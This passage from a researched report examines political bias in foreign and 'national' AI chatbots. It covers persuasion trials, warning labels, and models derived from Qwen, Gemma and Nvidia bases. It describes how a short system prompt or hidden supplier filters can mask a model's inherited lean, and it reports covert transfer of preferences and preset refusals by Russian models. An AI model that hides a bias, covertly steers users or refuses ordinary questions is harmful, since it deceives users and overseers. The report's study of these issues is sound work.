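The transcripts make a moderate effect less likely. Another model, which could not see the labels, rated how much each message agreed with the chatbot's position. Participants moved toward agreeing with the "Chinese" chatbot about as quickly as with the "American" one.

The researchers' introduction may have helped the chatbot, because it described the chatbot as a state-of-the-art product at the forefront of its country's technology, which reads more like advertising than a warning. They also excluded 40 people who couldn't recall details of the experiment such as the model's name or country. This made sense for measuring the label's effect, but a real label would also be shown to people who don't notice it.

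Most importantly, the chatbot presented as Chinese was not a Chinese model, so its answers had none of the omissions or official phrases that audits have found in Chinese models. It also did not argue for anything that would benefit Beijing. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might be more suspicious of a Chinese model that defends China's position on Taiwan or trade, and they would like to see this tested.

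### The experiments still missing

Hewitt and colleagues tested real models from two countries but avoided the subjects on which those countries disagree. Liu and colleagues changed the label but kept the model the same. A better experiment would combine the two by using a real Chinese model and a real American one, each shown under its true label or the other's. Participants would discuss Taiwan or Huawei with a model that had not been told to persuade them, and a control group would chat about travel.

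Such a trial is feasible. If opinions varied as much as they did in Liu and colleagues' study, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups would take about 1,200 people in each, and the British trials had more than 76,000 participants. The language used would also matter, because Chinese models lean much less in English than in Chinese. An experiment on English-speaking Americans might find almost no effect even if Chinese speakers in Singapore were getting quite different answers.

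The effect of omitted information is harder to study, because omission often keeps opinions from changing. For example, a student who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo might ask a chatbot for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates and get one that leaves him out. Her opinion of the Chinese government is the same before and after, so the usual method would record no effect. A researcher would have to compare her with a student who got the full list, and test both students' knowledge as well as their opinions. None of the persuasion trials described here did this.

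Long-term use is the other large gap, since all these experiments involved short conversations. In the 2025 British trials, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. What that means for regular users depends on what happens to the remainder. Suppose a conversation each month moves someone 3 points, and 40 per cent of that, or 1.2 points, is left a month later:

- If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5 points, however long she goes on.
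- If the remainder is permanent, a year of conversations leaves her 12 × 1.2 = 14.4 points from where she began.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues saw the effects decay substantially within months, which makes the first case more likely. But they did not test repeated conversations. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might come to trust it more, or get used to its habits and discount them.

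There is little evidence from countries whose governments make these claims. Most of the trials took place in the United States or Britain. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China about their trust in the two chatbots, not about changes in their political opinions. No comparable persuasion trial seems to exist for Russian users of ChatGPT or Emirati users of any foreign model. Putin may have had persuasion research in mind when he referred in November 2026 to scientific confirmation of his fears, but the published trials do not confirm that foreign models are changing Russians' values.

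Studies of older media suggest how researchers could fill this gap. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) describes an experiment that showed Americans pro-China videos from TikTok influencers or Chinese state media, then asked them about China's economy and political system. Participants could also sign a petition commemorating Tiananmen, which tests conviction better than a survey slider does. The paper cites a 19-country study in which watching CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, changed attitudes towards China. In *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, Kao (2026) reports a field experiment during Taiwan's 2020 election on the effects of the China Times, a Beijing-backed media group, and notes that evidence on such outlets remains scarce. An experimenter could replace the newspaper with a chatbot and keep much of the design.

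The results for television may not apply to chatbots. A CGTN viewer gets a steady supply of material about China, whereas someone who uses Qwen for cooking and homework may go months without asking about the country. But when Qwen users do ask, they choose the question themselves and may assume the answer is neutral.

### Whether an origin label would protect users

A label naming a chatbot's country of origin would be much less restrictive than a ban, because people could still use foreign models and judge the answers for themselves. Liu and colleagues doubt that a label would work on its own, because their participants knew where the chatbot supposedly came from and their views still shifted just as much.

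Warnings about bias have been more effective at reducing persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Before the conversation, they told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. The share of people who completely gave up the mistaken belief fell from 34 to 22 per cent. Participants who had seen this warning also wrote more and argued more.

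In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found an even larger effect from a warning that named no party or country. It said that models can make honest mistakes but can also be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced opinion change by 48 per cent. Also telling users which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

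| What users learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is Chinese (Liu and colleagues) | None detected; a cut of a quarter could have escaped notice |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28 per cent less |
| Chatbots can have instructions to persuade you (Orchinik and Rand) | 48 per cent less |

The experiments used different topics and models, so the table is not a strict ranking. Liu and colleagues' limits are wide enough that the first two results might not conflict. If they do differ, one plausible reason is that a user who is told a model is Chinese knows where it comes from but has to guess what is wrong with its answers. In a debate about social media, she has no reason to think the maker's nationality matters. Liu and colleagues offer another possibility, that many Americans feel more hostile to the opposing party than to China.

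A more useful label might therefore describe the model's behaviour. A Chinese model's label could read "This model may omit criticism of the Chinese government, especially in Chinese". Nobody seems to have tested such a label, and Orchinik and Rand's warnings were about a model instructed to persuade, which may not be true of an ordinary foreign chatbot. The wording of their warnings would also suit American models, though US officials would probably be less willing to apply it to them.

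Warnings can make people resist good information as well as bad. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and defended the consensus among economists, so the people who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. They also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

Official speeches about foreign models may work as warnings of this kind. When Putin tells Russians that such models carry alien values, some of them may trust ChatGPT less on every subject, including the war in Ukraine, where its answers are more accurate than those of Yandex's assistant. That would suit a government that wants to protect its own account of events. A careful warning would name the subjects on which a model is unreliable, so that users could still trust it on others.

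Country labels can also mislead. A Singaporean who writes in Chinese might choose a model labelled American to avoid Beijing's influence, but American models also become more favourable to China when used in Chinese. A product may combine a Chinese base model with American post-training, so its label would have to name one country or both.

The information needed for an origin label would often be missing because, as Colville and colleagues point out, the licences of Chinese open-weight models do not require developers to disclose which base model they used. A disclosure rule would fix that, but the label might still make no difference to users.

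Disclosure is more useful earlier in the supply chain. A hospital or ministry that knows which base model a product contains can test it on subjects relevant to its work, in the languages its staff use, and reject it or ask for changes. It can do this once for thousands of people, who would otherwise each have to notice the small print and remember it during a conversation.

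## Do national models keep foreign values out?

Unlike labels and warnings, a national model is meant to replace the foreign one, but many national models are foreign models with further training. Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* analyses 50 language-model projects that governments outside the United States and China were backing by January 2026. Of the 40 whose developers disclose their approach, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the base models. Only one project used Alibaba's Qwen before 2025, but a new one adopted it in every quarter of that year.

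Russia's law allows a "national" model to include foreign components under an open-source licence. Whether such a model keeps foreign values out depends on how much of the foreign base model's behaviour remains after adaptation.

### What one model takes from another

A derivative model starts with all of its base model's parameters. Further training changes them in whatever way lowers the error on the new text. If that text is Malay recipes and Thai school exams, changing an answer about Taiwan would do little to lower the error, so the old answer may survive. It may also shift by accident, because the same parameters are used for many subjects.

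Distillation can pass on behaviour even between models that share no parameters. In its fullest form, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. Suppose that after the words "Taiwan is", the teacher gives 0.8 to "part" and 0.2 to "a", while the student gives 0.3 and 0.7. The student's error is −(0.8 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.7), or about 1.03. The error reaches its minimum of about 0.50 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, at which point the student has copied the teacher's political preference as well as its grammar.

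A developer who has only a chatbot's finished answers can copy less. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well but gained little factual accuracy on tasks outside their training data. Framing, hedging and refusal are largely matters of style, so they probably transfer more easily than knowledge. The transfer is uneven, though. One model distilled from a DeepSeek model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs that the original had denied, while another, trained on R1's answers, often wrote even less secure code for politically sensitive clients than R1 did.

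Some evidence also suggests that a model can pick up another model's preferences from training data that doesn't mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Student models trained only on those numbers sometimes named cats as their favourite animal. If political preferences passed on in this way, nobody could remove them by reading the training text. But the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, so it may not arise when a developer retrains a whole model.

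### Singapore's changing foundations

Singapore's SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) has been built on several foreign models. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, described it as one of two national models in a S$70 million state programme. The versions in *SEA-LION* (2025) were built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Later that year the developer, AI Singapore, adopted Alibaba's Qwen. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Alibaba had trained the Qwen base model on 36 trillion tokens, and the new SEA-LION version was trained on 100 billion more in Southeast Asian languages. Those additional tokens are less than 0.3 per cent of the total, although text used late in training tends to have a disproportionate effect on a model.

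AI Singapore built the May 2026 version of SEA-LION, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, from two Chinese models. According to its documentation, the developers started with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and distilled a much larger Qwen model into it, using English and seven Southeast Asian languages, including Vietnamese and Malay, but not Chinese. Audits have found Qwen's lean to be strongest in Chinese, the language in which this training probably changed the model least. The documentation lists tests of translation, reasoning, cultural knowledge and toxicity, but none of political positions.

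A Vietnamese ministry that adopted this model might want to know how it describes the Paracel Islands, which China controls and Vietnam claims. If the larger Qwen favoured China's claim when answering in Vietnamese, distillation could have strengthened that bias in SEA-LION. The ministry could test this by asking SEA-LION and both Qwen models the same questions in Vietnamese.

IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page by Singapore's media and technology regulator, says SEA-LION builds on Gemma, Llama and Qwen, "inheriting their strengths" while filling a gap in the region's languages. The government has not presented the project as a defence against Chinese or American values. As a way to fill the language gap, the method works well. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a newer family built on Nemotron 3, from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The larger model's score on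 a set of Southeast Asian tests rose from 49.3 to 63.4. Continued pretraining of the smaller one took less than five days on 32 processors, which most governments could afford.

### Japanese models with a Chinese base

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, tested whether Chinese political training survives in models that Japanese companies have adapted. They found 19 such models, publicly released by six companies and all based on Qwen or DeepSeek. They asked 300 questions in Chinese, taken from a collection that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written to check compliance with core socialist values. They then counted answers containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

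On average, 17 Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.7 per cent for four Japanese derivatives and 5.8 per cent for four versions of Llama. Two of the derivatives never refused or hedged, but one did so 11 per cent of the time and another 35.7 per cent, close to the Chinese average. When asked about Taiwan, one derivative called the island an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution.

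All four derivatives had gone through continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone does not explain the difference. Ito and Takaguchi could not tell what had removed the political behaviour from two of the models. They also read the answers themselves and confirmed that the behaviour had decreased. Their word count alone could not establish this, because a model that always gave Beijing's view without apologising could score zero.

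The questions also make the refusals hard to interpret. One asks how to use false information to win support for the Uyghur independence movement. Developers in any country might train a model to refuse that, and one of the Llama models refused 21.3 per cent of the questions. The inherited behaviour may also be weaker in Japanese, the language most of a Japanese company's customers will use. Even so, Japan's economy ministry and its research-funding agency had some of the 19 models registered in a joint project as "domestic base models", a label that would leave an official who relied on it unaware that the base was Chinese.

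### One model adapted for Ukrainians and Russians

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested whether adapting a model for a particular public also gives it that public's politics. The study used Google's Gemma 3 and three models derived from it. Saiga is meant for Russian speakers and Lapa for Ukrainian speakers. MamayLM comes from a Bulgarian institute but is also intended for Ukraine.

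The researchers chose ten disputes about the war and Ukrainian history, such as whether the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 were an American-organised coup. For each, they described the internationally recognised account and the Russian narrative, and asked the model to divide 100 per cent between them. They did this in English, Ukrainian and Russian, once as a formal analytical task and once conversationally. The table gives the averages for the analytical task in Russian.

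| Model | Intended for | Probability given to the recognised account |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian speakers | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | General use | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian speakers | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian speakers | 78% |

The gap was widest on the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. Saiga gave the recognised account 95 per cent and Lapa only 30. Both models' answers listed similar facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right, but Saiga's labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa's treated them as a respectable historical position. Lapa was also 12 points below the four-model average when asked in Ukrainian.

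Kamińska and Klynina call this a paradox. Without examining the training data, they suggest that Lapa's developers used mostly literary and everyday text, whereas Saiga's may have included Russian-language writing that rebuts the Kremlin. MamayLM makes the pattern less paradoxical, because it and Lapa, both built for Ukrainians, differ from their shared base model in opposite political directions. A model's intended audience is therefore a poor guide to its politics.

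The percentages are also less reliable than they look. One of Gemma's answers described the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation as much stronger than the evidence against, but gave that position 35 per cent. When the same question was put conversationally, the figure was 75 per cent. Ten questions about one conflict are too few to establish how adaptation works in general, but enough to show that a government has to test its own model. Saiga's answers rejected the Kremlin's narratives more firmly than those of the American original, so it would not have suited an official in Moscow who wanted a patriotic chatbot.

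### Removing Chinese censorship on purpose

Other developers have tried to change a model's politics directly. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 and named the result R1-1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to *R1dacted*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The retrained model answered the questions that R1 had refused, and its reasoning was about as good as R1's. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports similar results from groups that edited or compressed R1's weights, and concludes that the model's censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask" nor "an immutable essence".

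*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) removed learned political censorship from four models. Three then gave accurate answers, but the fourth, Qwen, did not.

A model altered to stop refusing questions can still favour Beijing's positions. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared a recent Qwen model with an "uncensored" copy published by volunteers. The original refused in 23 of 27 answers about the Tiananmen crackdown, and the copy never refused. But the copy affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with a probability of 77 per cent in traditional Chinese characters, 98 per cent in simplified characters and 80 per cent in English. It also sometimes used official Chinese names for the events of 1989 as if they were neutral. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the dispute, but he published the wording of his questions and tried alternatives.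 Calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" cut the copy's agreement to 33 per cent in traditional characters and 9 per cent in English, but agreement was still 80 per cent in simplified characters.

Building a national model on an American one does not remove the problem. When Ko put the same statement to Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an Nvidia model, the probability that it agreed was 91 per cent in simplified characters, which mainland Chinese and Singaporeans use, but only 6 per cent in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Nvidia lists text generated by Chinese models among its training data, but Ko could not establish whether it affected the result. Ordinary web pages are another possible source. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese-language documents, those in simplified characters that mentioned Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. Singapore's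 newest SEA-LION uses a different Nvidia model, so its developers would have to run this test themselves.

Ko found that a short system prompt could cover up the lean. On his scale, −1 means consistent agreement with Beijing's positions and +1 with Taipei's. The uncensored Qwen scored between −0.15 and +0.20, depending on the script and language. When he added a four-sentence prompt describing the Republic of China (Taiwan) as a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction, the scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97. The prompt supplied the answers to many of the questions, so the result measures how readily the model follows instructions. Ko presumes that the opposite instructions would work equally well. A developer could therefore quickly hide a model's inherited position on a known subject behind the government's own.

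### Russian models and Russian politicians

A model in Russia's "national" category could reflect the politics of more than one country. Yandex has built on the Chinese model Qwen, so one of its models may combine Chinese training, Russian post-training and a Russian filter. Examiners who test it for traditional values would probably ask about family and patriotism. They might not think to ask who started the fighting on Damansky Island in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese border troops clashed and each government blamed the other. They would have no reason to object to an answer about Taiwan inherited from Qwen, because Moscow officially agrees with Beijing on that issue.

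The best evidence on what Russian developers add comes from before the new law. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals, mainly in descriptions of political figures collected by Buyl and colleagues. They analysed more than 156,000 answers from 14 models about 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and military figures. Only 3.3 per cent were refusals, but Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia.

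Many of these refusals were identical preset messages, which suggests a filter outside the model. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former American president's son, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and offered a link to Yandex search. Noels and colleagues tested versions from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

Like Russian companies, some Chinese and American companies took the most care over politicians close to home. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and Google's Gemini, with its normal safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it relatively often left out accusations or praise that at least 80 per cent of models mentioned.

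Despite GigaChat's refusals, GigaChat-Max usually chose the American account of a historical event over the Soviet one in the multiple-choice test described earlier. The two results fit a model that learned much of its history from Western sources and then had a filter added for Russian politics. Such a filter would block foreign accounts of Russian politicians without providing Russian ones. Yandex's assistant Alice comes closer to replacing foreign values, since it endorsed Kremlin positions in most of its Russian-language answers about Ukraine. Neither assistant gave users a fuller account of Russia than a foreign chatbot would.

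### Quality, chips and users who go elsewhere

A national model can keep foreign values only from the people who use it, and weak performance discourages use. According to the Atlantic Council, Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, told Reuters in June 2026 that the first systems his bank offers to other countries might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. Russians can still legally choose a foreign chatbot for most purposes, and Chinese programmers pay relay services to reach American ones.

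Refusals give people another reason to use foreign models. Someone who asks GigaChat about a Russian minister and gets a preset message may ask DeepSeek instead, or ChatGPT through a virtual private network. If many people do this, they will use the domestic model for recipes and homework but ask foreign models the political questions that the government was worried about.

Russia struggles to buy the chips it needs to build a better model. The Atlantic Council cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, not counting some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. Using them would give Beijing some of the power over supply that Putin fears the West having, though it would not put Chinese opinions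 into GigaChat's answers.

Developers who adapt open-weight models also depend on foreign companies to keep releasing them. Chavez notes that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. Singapore was able to turn to Nvidia for a newer base model, but a country under sanctions may find that harder.

A national model also inherits technical weaknesses from its base model. AI Singapore kept the Nvidia tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the trained model. The Nvidia tokenizer cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A question in Khmer therefore takes more computing, and less of a long Khmer document fits within the model's token limit.

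### Who would control an exported Russian model

Russia wants to sell its models to other governments as a way to escape dependence on Western technology. The Atlantic Council reports that three articles of the new law deal with promotion or sales abroad. Vedyakhin said Sberbank was looking to sell to governments that couldn't afford to develop their own model. He promised them lower prices and systems that developers could adapt locally.

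The law does not specify what such a customer would own. The differences between the possible arrangements are large.

| What the buyer gets | Who can change the answers | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a service in Russia | The supplier, at any time, through new weights, hidden instructions or filters | The service stops |
| A copy on its own machines, with the supplier's updates | The buyer, as far as the contract allows, and the supplier with each update | The copy keeps working but grows out of date |
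| A copy, the right to retrain it and staff who can do so | The buyer | The buyer can maintain it |

Suppose a West African education ministry buys a Russian chatbot for its schools, and a pupil asks why Russian soldiers are in a neighbouring country. If the supplier ran the chatbot, it could change the answer overnight for every school, and the ministry might never notice. If the ministry ran a copy on its own machines, it could test the answer before term started and refuse any update that altered it. Even then, the bias from the original training would remain in the weights unless the ministry's staff found it and trained it out.

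A Russian rule may push suppliers towards hosting exported models in Russia. "Sovereign" and "national" models must run in data centres in Russia, which is hard to combine with running a copy in the buyer's country. The law does not specify how a supplier would serve a foreign customer. The Atlantic Council warns that a service hosted or managed from Russia could expose foreign users to Russian surveillance law, and that nothing in the AI law guarantees their protection.

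Many governments would face similar questions if they rented a chatbot from OpenAI or Alibaba. They can avoid some of these questions by downloading an open-weight model such as Gemma or Qwen for free. According to Chavez, 43 of the 50 state-backed projects release their weights in some form or have promised to. Sberbank would therefore have to offer something more, such as local adaptation, technical support or filters that a government can set to suit its politics. A buyer that also wants independence could ask for a full copy of the weights, the right to reject updates and a list of everything the filters block.
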